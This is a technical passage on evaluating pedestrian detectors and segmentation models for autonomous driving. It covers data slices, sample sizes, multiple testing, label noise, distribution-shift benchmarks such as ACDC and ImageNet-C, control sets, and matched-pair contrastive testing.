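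Both versions list the same detectors and the same numbers of labelled pedestrians, so the large skin-tone gap probably came from how the results were processed. The gap had been highly significant, but a significance test accounts for chance in the sample, not for a mistake that affects a whole slice.

The choice of metric can also affect whether a test finds a disparity. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a test of another detector on equal numbers of images for each skin tone. Average recall was higher for lighter-skinned people, but a second metric, based on the detector's confidence, showed no significant disparity.

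### How much data each slice needs

Every new attribute divides the data further. Five kinds of weather, three levels of light and four distance bands make 60 cells. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate in one cell is below 1%, a team needs 299 independent pedestrians with no misses, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. All 60 cells together require 17,940. If the detector misses one pedestrian in a cell, that cell requires 473.

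These are minimum numbers, and a good detector will often fail such a test. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of detecting all 299 pedestrians in one cell and practically no chance of doing so in all 60. The running requirement is easier to meet, since detecting 29 out of 29 pedestrians is enough to show a recall above 0.90. A cell with only 20 pedestrians cannot pass, even if the detector finds them all.

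Real datasets often fall short of such numbers. The four datasets of Li and colleagues contained too little fog and snow to analyse, and only 277 images with rain. In the revised version of their paper, all eight miss rates for children in rain are multiples of 5%, which suggests that the slice contained about 20 children. The average age gap was no smaller in rain (21.6 points) than in dry weather (21.3 points), but with so few children, three of the four detectors designed specifically for pedestrians no longer showed a significant gap. This loss of significance therefore does not support the paper's suggestion that rain may reduce bias.

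A team can deliberately collect more data in rare conditions. For example, it might record as many pedestrians in night fog as in clear daylight, then weight the results by how often each condition occurs on the road. It can also merge cells, or fit a statistical model that shares data between neighbouring cells, so that recall at 60 metres helps to estimate recall at 70. Merging and modelling both reduce the data needed by assuming that the detector behaves similarly in similar conditions. This assumption is weakest where a detector fails abruptly, for example once fog passes a certain density.

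### Real differences and chance

If a team tests 60 cells for a weakness at the 5% level, it should expect about three false alarms even if the detector performs equally well in all of them. The chance of at least one false alarm is 95% if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the level by the number of tests, which lowers it here to about 0.08%. This prevents most false alarms but also makes real weaknesses harder to detect.

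No correction for multiple testing is needed when the aim is to show that every cell meets its requirement. If one cell truly fails, the team can wrongly declare success only if that cell passes by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many other cells there are. But a detector that meets every requirement is more likely to fail the evaluation as the number of cells grows.

The worst cell also tends to look worse than it is. Suppose true recall is 0.95 in all 60 cells and each contains 100 pedestrians. The lowest measured recall will then typically be around 0.90. A team should therefore retest the worst cell on new recordings before changing the detector.

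Small slices can also exaggerate differences between retrained models. D'Amour and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether slice size alone could explain why the accuracy of their ten skin-condition classifiers varied more within some skin types than overall. They repeatedly shuffled the skin-type labels among the test images, which produced random slices of the original sizes but unrelated to skin type. For each random slice, they computed how much accuracy varied between the ten classifiers. The p-value is the share of shuffles with at least as much variation as in the real slice.

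| Skin type | Images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV stands out, and the evidence for it is weak because a Bonferroni correction for four tests would raise its p-value to 0.12. D'Amour and colleagues call the results exploratory.

The same idea works for differences between slices. In the fog example, a tester could shuffle the labels "clear" and "fog" among the 2,000 pedestrians and recompute the gap each time. Fewer than 1% of the shuffles would produce a gap of 3 points or more in either direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Shuffling the labels separately within day and night scenes would show that chance could easily explain the remaining gap of about 1 point. If many pedestrians come from the same clip, the tester has to shuffle whole clips.

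### Wrong labels

All these calculations depend on correct condition labels, which even people often cannot provide. Li and colleagues had to exclude 1,840 of 5,917 images because neither the two annotators nor the arbitrator could determine whether it was raining.

For large datasets, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, let a model assign the labels. They use CLIP, which matches images with descriptions in words, and then correct the miss rates for its mistakes. Let C be the set of objects that CLIP labels as belonging to a slice, with observed miss rate e₁, and let e₀ be the miss rate among the rest. Let p₁ be the share of C that truly belongs to the slice and p₀ the share of the rest that truly does not. If the detector's misses do not depend on CLIP's mistakes, the true miss rate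 in the slice is

e = (e₁p₀ − e₀(1 − p₁)) / (p₁ + p₀ − 1).

For example, suppose 70% of the pedestrians labeled "fog" are really in fog and 95% of the others are in clear weather. The detector misses 9.2% of the pedestrians labeled "fog" and 5.3% of the others. Measured recall in fog is therefore 0.908, which appears to meet the floor, but mislabeled clear scenes have raised it. The formula gives a true miss rate in fog of 11%, so true recall is 0.89, which is below the floor.

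The correction requires p₁ and p₀, so a sample of the labels still has to be checked by hand. It also assumes that the two models make mistakes independently, which Gannamaneni and colleagues found is not always true. CLIP labels portraits well but does worse on pedestrians in street scenes, where poor light and occlusion make labelling harder. The same conditions make pedestrians hard to detect, so the two models may well fail on the same people. The full formula has additional terms for dependent mistakes, but estimating them takes extensive human work.

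### Slices that nobody named

A team can only split results by attributes it has thought of. If a detector misses people who carry large umbrellas, a table of results by weather and distance may show only a modest weakness in rain. Slice discovery is the automatic search for groups of similar inputs on which a model does badly.

One approach groups images or objects by their embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent them, and looks for groups with many errors. It needs no predefined attributes, but a person or a second model must work out what each group has in common. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), for instance, shows a slice of pedestrians from a driving dataset as rows of sample images. Many earlier tools process the whole image, which suits classification, but *VISLIX* (2025) points out that the relevant parts for object detection are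 the object and its surroundings.

Gannamaneni and colleagues instead search through combinations of attributes that safety experts have defined. Their method ranks slices by error rate and size and returns descriptions such as "male and more than 90% occluded", so developers know at once what data to collect. The search can reveal combinations that nobody had considered, but it cannot find a weakness involving umbrellas, for example, unless the experts included umbrellas as an attribute.

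*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to get around this limit by having a language model propose the conditions, such as "lying on the ground" or "at night" for bicycles. Other proposals come from descriptions of the actual images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits a proposed condition, from 0 to 1, and the method keeps conditions for which errors increase with the score. A high error rate in a group is not enough, because the group may be noisy or the vision-language model may have scored a match that isn't there.

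A benchmark of over 12,000 public images was built to test the method. Three researchers examined the errors of several detectors and a segmentation model and defined 42 slices, and annotators spent 1,500 hours assigning errors to them. On the detection slices, the method's ten highest-ranked results had a precision of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best alternative.

The benchmark makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Its makers replaced all model outputs outside the 42 slices with correct answers, so scattered errors with no common cause cannot mislead a method. The benchmark also includes only slices that experts could name. When an automatic search covers hundreds of proposed conditions, some will show a higher error rate by chance. A discovered slice is therefore best treated as a hypothesis, which the team can test by naming the condition, collecting new recordings that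 fit it and measuring recall on them, as it would for fog.

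## Shifted evaluation: results on data unlike the training data

Slicing a test set, by hand or by automatic search, can only reveal a detector's weaknesses on recordings the team already has. If all the recordings come from clear days on German streets, slicing cannot show how the detector performs in fog or in another country. The team needs test data from outside the training distribution to measure that.

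### When fog is a slice and when it is a shift

Let P be the training distribution, which covers the sensor inputs x together with their correct answers y. A shifted evaluation takes its test data from a second distribution P′ and computes the average score

S(P′) = E[s(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P′.

Here f is the model and s is the score for a single case. If s is 1 for each pedestrian the detector finds and 0 for each one it misses, then S is recall.

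Whether foggy test images are a shift depends on the training data. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) describe data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or countries, in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts. Each domain d has a share q_d of the training data and a share q′_d of the test data. Fog and clear weather can be two such domains. If the training data included the same kind of fog, the foggy test images are a slice, and the team can predict the effect of more fog by reweighting the recall on each slice. If the training data included no fog, q_d for fog was zero and the same images are a shift.

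Koh and colleagues point out that a domain may be present in the training data but very rare, so the boundary between shifted and unshifted data is not sharp. Training a detector on thin daytime mist also does little to prepare it for dense fog at night, even if annotators tag both as "fog".

### Changes in inputs, class frequencies and labels

In an input shift, such as one caused by fog or a new lens, the images or point clouds change but the correct answer for a given input does not. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts natural shifts in driving into environmental noise such as severe weather, sensor noise such as wrong camera exposure, and object noise.

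A shift in class frequencies, meaning how often each kind of object occurs, can change a metric even if the detector handles each object as well as before. For example, a detector that finds 900 of 1,000 pedestrians in a city and adds 50 false boxes has a precision of 900/950, or 0.95. On rural roads with 100 pedestrians and the same number of false boxes, it finds 90 and its precision drops to 90/140, or 0.64. Recall stays at 0.90.

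Labels can also change meaning between datasets, so the same image can have a different correct answer. A2D2, a driving dataset from Audi, has separate classes for normal streets and drivable cobblestone. A model that learned a single class "road" may lose points on cobblestones for an answer that would be correct under its training labels. Differences also arise when researchers add missing annotations to a dataset. ACDC, the adverse-weather dataset mentioned earlier, had no boxes for traffic lights and signs, so *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) derived them from the segmentation masks. Two traffic lights that touch in the mask might then share one box, whereas a human annotator would have drawn two.

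### Three ways to build the test data

The easiest way to create shifted test data is to transform every input in an existing test set. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes Foggy Cityscapes and RainCityscapes, which add fog or rain to the clear images of Cityscapes. The original labels remain valid because the objects stay in the same place, and the tester can choose the density of the fog.

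A team can also collect data in a new place, season or kind of weather. This captures effects that nobody thought to simulate, but it takes a lot of work. Annotating the 4,006 images in ACDC took an average of 3.3 hours each, or more than 13,000 hours in total. It takes less work to withhold part of an existing dataset from training and test on that part. For instance, Koh and colleagues trained a model on the New York images in BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, and tested it on the California images.

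Finally, the tester can change the sensor. *MUSES* (2024) provides recordings from an ordinary camera, a lidar, a radar and an event camera, which reports changes in brightness instead of full frames. A new dataset often differs from the training data in several ways at once. *Panoptic-CUDAL* (2025) consists of lidar scans from rainy conditions in rural Australia, so a model trained in a dry European city would be tested on new roads, new weather and probably a different lidar.

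### Graded corruptions and the mean corruption error

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation photos, each at five severities. Three are types of noise, four are types of blur, four imitate weather (snow, frost, fog and changed brightness), and four are digital changes such as pixelation.

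Some corruptions are much harder than others, so a plain average of the errors would depend mostly on the hardest. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Let E(f, s, c) be the share of images that model f classifies wrongly under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c),

where both sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions. A model with an mCE of 100% does about as badly as AlexNet.

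A second measure removes the errors that the model already makes on clean images:

relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)].

The two measures can rank models differently, as these results from 2019 show (all in per cent, lower is better):

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
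| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |

ResNet-50 makes far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its relative mCE is worse. Suppose AlexNet's error on one corruption is 80% and ResNet-50's is 61%. ResNet-50's corruption error is then 61/80, or 76%. But its error has risen 37.1 points from its clean level and AlexNet's only 36.5, so ResNet-50's relative corruption error is 37.1/36.5, or 102%. A weaker model's error is already high on clean images, so it has less room to rise.

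In the running requirement, absolute error corresponds to the floor and the relative measure to the limit on the fall. Absolute error matters more when choosing a model to put in a car, because a missed pedestrian is equally dangerous whether or not the detector would have found her in clear weather. The relative measure is better for judging whether a new design copes better with corruption or is just more accurate overall. DenseNet-121 does better than ResNet-50 on both measures despite its higher clean error, so a team that compared them only on clean images would have chosen ResNet-50, which does worse under corruption.

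The mCE is an average, so it can hide a weakness in fog. Fog makes up one fifteenth of it, so a rise of 15 points in the corruption error for fog adds only one point to the mCE. The three types of noise together make up a fifth. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) warns that a benchmark can give some kinds of robustness too much weight, because robustness to one corruption may be correlated with robustness to another. A team with a fog requirement should look at the fog result on its own. Even that result would not show whether a model meets the requirement in the running example, because the fog in ImageNet-C is a random cloud pattern laid over a photo and its five severity levels do not correspond to visibility in metres.

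Benchmarks for driving can keep the formula and replace classification error with 1 minus the average precision or 1 minus the mean IoU. Kamann and Rother test segmentation this way on corrupted street scenes. For three-dimensional object detection, Li, Liu and colleagues describe a benchmark by Dong and colleagues with 27 corruptions, which cover weather, sensor noise, motion distortion, deformed objects and misaligned sensors. Tests with single photos cannot include misalignment. If the lidar has moved slightly relative to the camera, a detector that combines the two may place the same pedestrian in two different spots.

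Corruptions of this kind still cause large losses in recent driving models, as SimpleBEV's results in simulated snow showed.

A corruption benchmark is a shifted evaluation only if the model has not trained on the same corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage such training, ask researchers to disclose it, and provide four extra corruptions for tuning. One of these, spatter, imitates rain or mud on the lens.

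### Real fog, darkness, rain and snow

*ACDC* contains about 1,000 Swiss images each of fog, night, rain and snow. The team recorded each condition separately, so the fog images show daytime fog without rain, and kept only stretches where the condition was intense. Annotators used the original video and a clear image of the same place to label unclear regions. Neighbouring video frames can reveal a pedestrian hidden by fog in the labelled image, so a model's failure to detect that pedestrian is more likely to be counted.

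The table shows the mean IoU (%) of three segmentation networks on ACDC. The last row is for the same HRNet design trained on ACDC instead of Cityscapes.

| Network and training data | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet, Cityscapes | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| DeepLabv3+, Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 41.6 |
| HRNet, Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
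| HRNet, ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |

HRNet had scored 80.4% on Cityscapes, so it lost 45 points. Training on ACDC images raised the score to 75.0% (last row), so the images are not simply too hard to segment. Their greater difficulty accounts for perhaps 5 of the 45 points, and most of the rest comes from the lack of suitable training data.

ACDC differs from Cityscapes in camera and country as well as in weather and lighting, and the camera and country seem to matter a great deal. DeepLabv3+ scored 45.7% on ACDC's fog images after training on Cityscapes and 68.7% after training on ACDC's fog images. When trained only on ACDC's rain images, it scored 65.2% in fog, and when trained only on the night images, 58.5%. Rain images thus recovered about 20 of the 23 missing points, and night images about 13, without any training on fog images from ACDC. Rain may resemble fog in lowering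 contrast, but night scenes look little like daytime fog, so much of the gain from night images probably comes from the camera and the Swiss roads.

These networks date from 2021 or earlier. Newer models trained on much larger image collections would probably lose less, so the figures show how large such a drop can be rather than what to expect today.

ACDC does not cover fog at night or rain at night. The ACG benchmark, which *BTSeg* (2023) describes, includes some combined conditions among its 922 images from four other datasets. However, its 121 foggy images are too few to support precise claims about fog.

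### From Cityscapes to other datasets

In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) took three segmentation models trained on Cityscapes and tested them on three other datasets: KITTI-360, from Karlsruhe in Germany; A2D2, from south-eastern Germany; and BDD100K, from the United States and Israel. The table gives IoU in per cent. For the two versions of DeepLabv3+, the component that extracts image features is in brackets.

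| Test data | PSPNet | DeepLabv3+ (MobileNet) | DeepLabv3+ (ResNet-101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 82.5 | 80.1 | 81.0 |
| KITTI-360 validation | 72.8 | 70.9 | 74.7 |
| A2D2 | 59.4 | 52.8 | 68.8 |
| BDD100K, USA | 46.9 | 47.6 | 57.5 |
| BDD100K, Israel | 45.1 | 42.0 | 57.3 |

PSPNet was the best model on Cityscapes, by 1.5 points, but DeepLabv3+ with ResNet-101 beat it on every other dataset, including by 12 points on the Israeli images. A team that chose PSPNet for its Cityscapes score would have had the weaker of these two models for all the other places.

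It is harder to say why the scores fell, because no test in the study isolates the effect of place, camera or labels. Scores fell least on KITTI-360, which was recorded close to the Cityscapes locations and labelled by similar rules. A2D2 is also German, but its classes are finer, and Henriksson and colleagues suspect that this lowered the scores more than they had expected. The models did worst on BDD100K, even though it uses the same 19 classes as Cityscapes. Some of its images were not taken facing straight ahead, and *ACDC* reports severe errors in BDD100K's labels for adverse conditions. Henriksson and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to models trained on a single dataset.

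Koh and colleagues found almost no drop in accuracy between places within BDD100K. Their model predicted whether each of nine kinds of object, such as cars or pedestrians, appeared anywhere in the image. Its accuracy was 87.9% on new images from New York and 86.9% on images from California. In a separate test, it did slightly better on non-daytime images than on a mixture of all times of day. The task probably explains much of this, because in the dark it is easier to recognise a car from its tail lights than to draw an accurate box around it. The small drop is therefore no evidence that a pedestrian detector would work equally well in both states.

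*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) avoids differences in camera and labelling by re-splitting one dataset. It tests trajectory prediction, the step after perception that forecasts where road users will move, so its figures do not apply to detectors, but its method could. In one benchmark, the test set consists of the 15% of scenes with the most vehicles and people that are irrelevant to the car's behaviour. Removing these road users from the scenes should barely change a sound model's predictions. For Wayformer, one of the models tested, the error in the predicted end point rose from 2.43 metres on familiar scenes to 2.94 metres on the test set (21%). With a random split of the data, the error differed by less than 1% between familiar and test scenes.

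A naive predictor that ignores the map and other road users got only 12% worse, but its error was already above 11 metres. Navarro and colleagues therefore report two scores, one for quality compared with the naive predictor and one for stability compared with the same model after a random split. They go too far in attributing all the differences to the shift. They trained each model only once per benchmark, so some of the differences may come from the random seed, and crowded scenes may be harder to predict even for a model trained on them.

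### The case for testing on unfamiliar data

Stratified and contrastive evaluation cannot fully test a model on conditions missing from its training data. An ordinary held-out test set contains the same conditions as the training data, and so do its slices. A contrastive test can introduce an unfamiliar condition, but only by changing a scene the team already has, and it is hard to turn a street in Munich into one in Tel Aviv. Since no description of the ODD is complete, any vehicle on public roads will eventually encounter something its training data lacked.

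If P′ is a representative sample of data from the city where a company wants to launch a taxi service, S(P′) estimates the model's performance there. The company can use this estimate to decide to postpone the launch without knowing why the model fails.

Shifted evaluation can expose differences between copies of a model that perform equally well on ordinary data, as D'Amour and colleagues showed. The usual size of these differences is less clear. In *WILDS*, the standard deviation between training runs averaged 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 points on familiar data, excluding two datasets whose shifted score covers only a small group. Koh and colleagues suggest that training on several domains, and choosing settings with a shifted validation set, may have kept the runs similar. A team that uses a shifted validation set has to keep it separate from P′, since tuning on the test data would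 make the result too optimistic.

### Control sets and the causes of a drop

A developer who wants to improve the model needs to know why it failed. The usual method compares the model's score on data from the shifted distribution P′ with its score on held-out data from the training distribution P. This changes both how well training prepared the model and how hard the test is, so a lower score on P′ could come from either. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with the task of finding wheat heads in photos of fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder to separate, so a model might score lower there even after training on local images.

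They solve this by keeping the test data fixed and changing the training data. They train one model on data from P and another on data from P′, then test both on P′. Training on P′ alone requires many labelled examples from the new domain, so they usually mix some into the original training data instead. For wheat, a model trained on the mixture scored 63.3% on the new fields, while the original model scored 49.6%. The 13.7-point difference measures the effect of not training on data from the new fields, separately from how difficult those fields are. HRNet's two scores on ACDC can be compared in the same way.

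A team that cannot retrain its model can add a control set, which shares everything with the shifted data except the condition of interest. Suppose that a pedestrian detector, trained without fog, has a recall of 0.95 on clear images from home. The team buys foggy images from abroad and measures a recall of 0.85. It then tests the detector on clear images from the same foreign source:

| | Clear | Fog |
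|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.95 | not tested |
| Abroad | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The control set of clear foreign images shows that 4 of the 10 points come from the change of source, which leaves 6 for fog. Without it, the team might attribute all 10 to fog.

With 1,000 independent pedestrians in each set, the 95% interval for the drop in recall is about 2 to 6 points for the change of source and about 3 to 9 points for fog. Recall in fog abroad is clearly below the required minimum of 0.90, because the upper end of its interval is 0.87. It is uncertain whether the drop from clear weather to fog exceeds the permitted 5 points, because the interval for that drop includes values above and below 5.

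The team may also want to predict recall in fog at home, where it has no foggy images. If the effects add, fog would lower recall by 6 points there too, to 0.89, and the detector would fail both clauses of the running requirement. But fog might instead multiply the miss rate. Abroad, fog raises that rate from 9% to 15%, a factor of 1.67. The same factor at home would raise it from 5% to 8.3%, giving a recall of about 0.92, and the detector would meet both clauses. The team can find out which assumption is right only by testing on foggy images from home.

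Results from Koh and colleagues suggest that the effects of separate shifts may not simply add up. In their satellite images, performance differed between regions only when the test images also came from later years than the training images. In other datasets, combining two shifts did not reduce performance further.

The 4 points for the change of source could still come from any mix of the foreign streets, the camera and the foreign annotators' rules on which half-hidden pedestrians to label. The team can check the effect of the labelling rules by relabelling a sample of the foreign images under its own. It also has to match the clear and foggy images by time of day and road type, or the 6 points for fog will include the effect of darkness.

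ACDC pairs every adverse image with a clear one, but *BTSeg* notes that the clear images originally had no segmentation labels. Even with labels, they would be an imperfect control set. The camera was in front of the windscreen for the clear and night recordings but behind it in fog, rain and snow, so the effect of the glass would be counted as an effect of the weather.

### Other shifts and pretrained models

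Good performance under one shift is weak evidence of good performance under another. DeepLabv3+ trained on ACDC's fog images scored 63.5% in rain but only 40.7% at night. Koh and colleagues cite studies in which models robust to artificial corruptions did poorly on photos from a different dataset. A team that expects fog, darkness and a new camera at the same time should test that combination, because passing a separate test for each does not show that the detector can handle all three together.

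Many perception models now start from a network that someone else has pretrained on a huge collection of images. If the contents of that collection are secret, the team doesn't know P and can't be sure that P′ differs from it. The collection may well include fog, and may even include the test images. The labels of *ACDC*'s 2,000 test images are private, but anyone can download the images.

For the running requirement, it does not matter whether the detector was trained on images of fog, as long as the test images are new. But if it was, the result no longer shows how the detector copes with unfamiliar conditions. Newly recorded fog images cannot have leaked into the pretraining data, but the detector may still have been trained on other images of fog. To test it on unfamiliar conditions, the team needs something the pretraining data cannot have contained, such as recordings from a sensor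 released after pretraining ended.

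## Contrastive evaluation: the same scene with one thing changed

The pedestrians and streets in a fog slice, or in foggy images from abroad, differ from those in the clear images, so part of a gap in recall may come from those differences, even with a control set. Contrastive evaluation avoids this by showing the detector the same pedestrian on the same street with and without fog.

### Metrics within a matched set

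D'Amour and colleagues define the test data for this design as a collection of matched sets

C = {z₁, z₂, …}, where zᵢ = (T₁(xᵢ), T₂(xᵢ), …).

Here xᵢ is a base input, such as a clear street scene, and each T is a transformation, such as adding fog of a given density. One of the transformations can leave the input unchanged, so that the set includes the original. The tester computes a metric within each set, then averages over the sets. The metric might measure how similar the outputs are or how they are ordered, for example whether the detector's confidence in a pedestrian falls steadily as the fog thickens.

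Researchers score a set in different ways. Suppose a model classifies an original image and four of its five altered versions correctly. Under the measure in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* (Zhong, Tian and Ray, 2020), the image's "neighbor accuracy" would be 5/6, or 83%. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021), a study of traffic-sign classifiers, counts an image as robust only if the model classifies every version correctly, so this image would fail. The strict count suits a requirement that must hold for every fog density in a range. But adding versions can lower the strict score and never raise it, so two models' scores are comparable only if both were tested on the same versions.

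### Outputs that should stay the same and outputs that should change

Moderate fog is a label-preserving change, because the pedestrian is still there and still visible. If d measures the distance between two outputs, the model f passes when

d(f(x), f(T(x))) ≤ ε

for some tolerance ε. A program that returns an empty list for every image passes this test perfectly, since its two outputs are always identical. Real detectors can have a milder form of the same fault. One that reports a pedestrian wherever it detects a zebra crossing will give the same output with and without fog as long as the stripes remain visible.

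The team therefore also needs tests in which the output should change. If the team removes the pedestrian from the picture, her box should disappear and all other boxes should stay. The empty-list program fails this test because it reports no box for her in the original picture, and the zebra-crossing detector fails because it still reports someone on the empty crossing.

A single change to a scene can require some outputs to stay the same and others to change with it. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) calls these requirements invariant and equivariant, respectively. When an object moves sideways in the image, its box should move by the same amount, but the size and class of the box should not change, and no other detection should appear or disappear.

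Whether a change preserves the label depends on the task. A mirrored pedestrian is still a pedestrian, but a mirrored "turn left" sign means "turn right", so Berghoff and colleagues flipped only signs whose class stayed the same. The strength of the change also matters. Fog with a visibility of 150 metres leaves a pedestrian at 40 metres recognisable, while much denser fog could hide her completely.

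### Where the pairs come from

The easiest way to make pairs is to transform existing images, for example by adding blur, noise or artificial fog. Corruption benchmarks use the same transformations, so they already contain matched sets, but their usual scores average over all the corrupted images without comparing each one to its clean original. A team that has run such a benchmark can get the paired results from its logs. But simple filters can make the test too easy. The classifiers that Berghoff and colleagues tested performed well when the whole image became brighter or darker, but much less well when some parts became brighter and others darker, as happens in sun and shade.

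In a simulator, the tester can save a scene and render it again with one setting changed. All road users stay exactly where they were. If the tester removes a pedestrian, the other road users stay in place and the simulator draws the background that the pedestrian had hidden. How realistic the result looks depends on the renderer.

Generative editing changes part of an existing image according to a text instruction. In 2020, Hu and colleagues left changes such as new clothes on a pedestrian to future work because they could not express them as formal transformations. Current editing models can attempt such changes.

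Driving past the same place in fog and in clear weather captures real fog, as in ACDC's pairs of adverse and clear images. But the pedestrians and many of the cars will have moved between drives. Such pairs can test perception of lane markings, signs and buildings, but a test of pedestrian detection would need a dummy or an actor in the same marked spot on both drives.

Neighbouring video frames require no editing. At ten frames a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres between frames, so a pedestrian 40 metres ahead looks only about 4% larger in the next one. If the detector finds her in three of four consecutive frames, the tester can spot the inconsistency without labels. However, neighbouring frames differ too little to show the effect of fog.

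### Matching boxes and pixels between versions

With labelled data, the tester compares the detector's boxes in each version with the same reference boxes, using the same IoU and confidence thresholds, and notes whether the detector found each pedestrian. If the change moves or rotates the scene, the tester has to move or rotate the reference boxes to match.

Without labels, the tester has to match the two lists of predicted boxes with each other. A simple method pairs the two boxes, one from each image, with the highest IoU, then repeats this with the remaining boxes until no pair exceeds the threshold. Boxes left over from the clear image count as lost and those left over from the foggy image as new. If the detector mistakes a lamp post for a person in clear weather but not in fog, the missing box counts as a loss even though the detector's output has improved.

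It helps to match boxes by position first and compare their classes afterwards, because a pedestrian who turns into a "cyclist" in fog is a different problem from one who disappears. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, separate the two steps through the identity

precision of detection = precision of localisation × precision of classification for localised objects.

Two person detectors had the same average precision, 0.39, but differed in how well they met the robustness requirements. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first scored 0.77 for localisation and 0.84 for classification, and the second scored 0.81 and 0.73. A planner that brakes for any obstacle would benefit more from the second detector, but a planner that predicts how a road user will move also needs the road user's class.

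For segmentation, the tester can compare the two outputs by computing the IoU between the predicted masks for each class, or by counting the pedestrians who lose most of their pixels. The share of unchanged pixels is a poor metric. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 high covers at most 0.2% of an image with two million pixels, so if she vanishes from the output entirely, at least 99.8% of the pixels can still agree.

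### The fog requirement on matched scenes

Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled pedestrians in clear scenes and adds artificial fog to each scene. The detector finds 950 of them without fog. With fog it loses 40 of these but finds 10 that it had missed before:

| | Found in fog | Missed in fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in clear weather | 910 | 40 | 950 |
| Missed in clear weather | 10 | 40 | 50 |
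| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Recall falls from 0.95 to 0.92, exactly as it did between the two slices in the stratified example. There the 95% interval for the drop ran from 0.8 to 5.2 points, which was too wide to establish the 5-point limit. For matched pairs, with b pedestrians lost, c gained and n in total, the standard error of the drop is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(50 − 0.9) / 1,000 ≈ 0.007.

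The interval is now 1.6 to 4.4 points, so the detector meets the 5-point limit for this artificial fog. Two separate groups would need nearly 2,500 pedestrians each to give an interval this narrow.

Pairing improves precision because some pedestrians are easy to detect in both versions and others are hard to detect in both. If the detector's results in fog were independent of its results in clear weather, 76 pedestrians would on average change from found to missed and 46 from missed to found. The drop would still be 30, but it would result from 122 changed outcomes instead of 50, and each changed outcome adds noise. Pairing does not help with the floor of 0.90, because that clause concerns only the foggy images. The interval for recall in fog is still 0.90 to 0.94.

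To test whether fog has any effect at all, statisticians use McNemar's test, which considers only the changed outcomes. If fog made no difference, losses and gains would be equally likely. The statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 30² / 50 = 18.

By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in 5% of tests and 18 in about one in 45,000, so the detector does get worse in this fog. But the requirement permits a small drop, and the statistic doesn't measure the size of the drop. A detector that lost 18 pedestrians and gained none would also have a statistic of 18, with a drop of only 1.8 points. The team should therefore base its verdict on the interval.

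The average also does not show that 50 outcomes changed to produce the net loss of 30. Some of these changes may come from pedestrians whose confidence scores are so close to the threshold that almost any change to the image moves their scores across it. In 2020, Hu and colleagues altered a street image with noise too faint for people to notice. The detector YOLO v4 then labelled a sign as a traffic light, but also found a car it had missed in the original.

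A team can measure this background instability by applying a harmless change, such as faint noise, to all 1,000 scenes. If the detector then loses 10 pedestrians and gains 10, fog probably accounts for most of the net loss of 30 but not for all 50 changes. Comparing confidence scores within each pair gives earlier warning than counting misses. A pedestrian whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.55 still counts as found at a threshold of 0.5, but slightly thicker fog might make the detector miss her.

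These calculations again treat the pedestrians as independent.

### What pairing offers over slices and shifts

In a contrastive test, the tester sets the fog directly, as Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness requires. Darkness cannot distort the comparison as it did in the stratified example, because every pedestrian appears at the same time of day in both versions. The size of the measured effect still depends on the base scenes. If fog does more harm at night and only a few of the scenes are dark, the measured drop in performance will be smaller than the drop for a vehicle that often drives at night.

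Matched sets also make failures easier to investigate. Developers can compare the images of the 40 missed pedestrians with the clear versions in which the detector found them, and check whether most of the pedestrians are far away or wear pale clothes. The same annotations apply to every version of a scene, so a tester can add five densities of fog to a labelled image without drawing new boxes.

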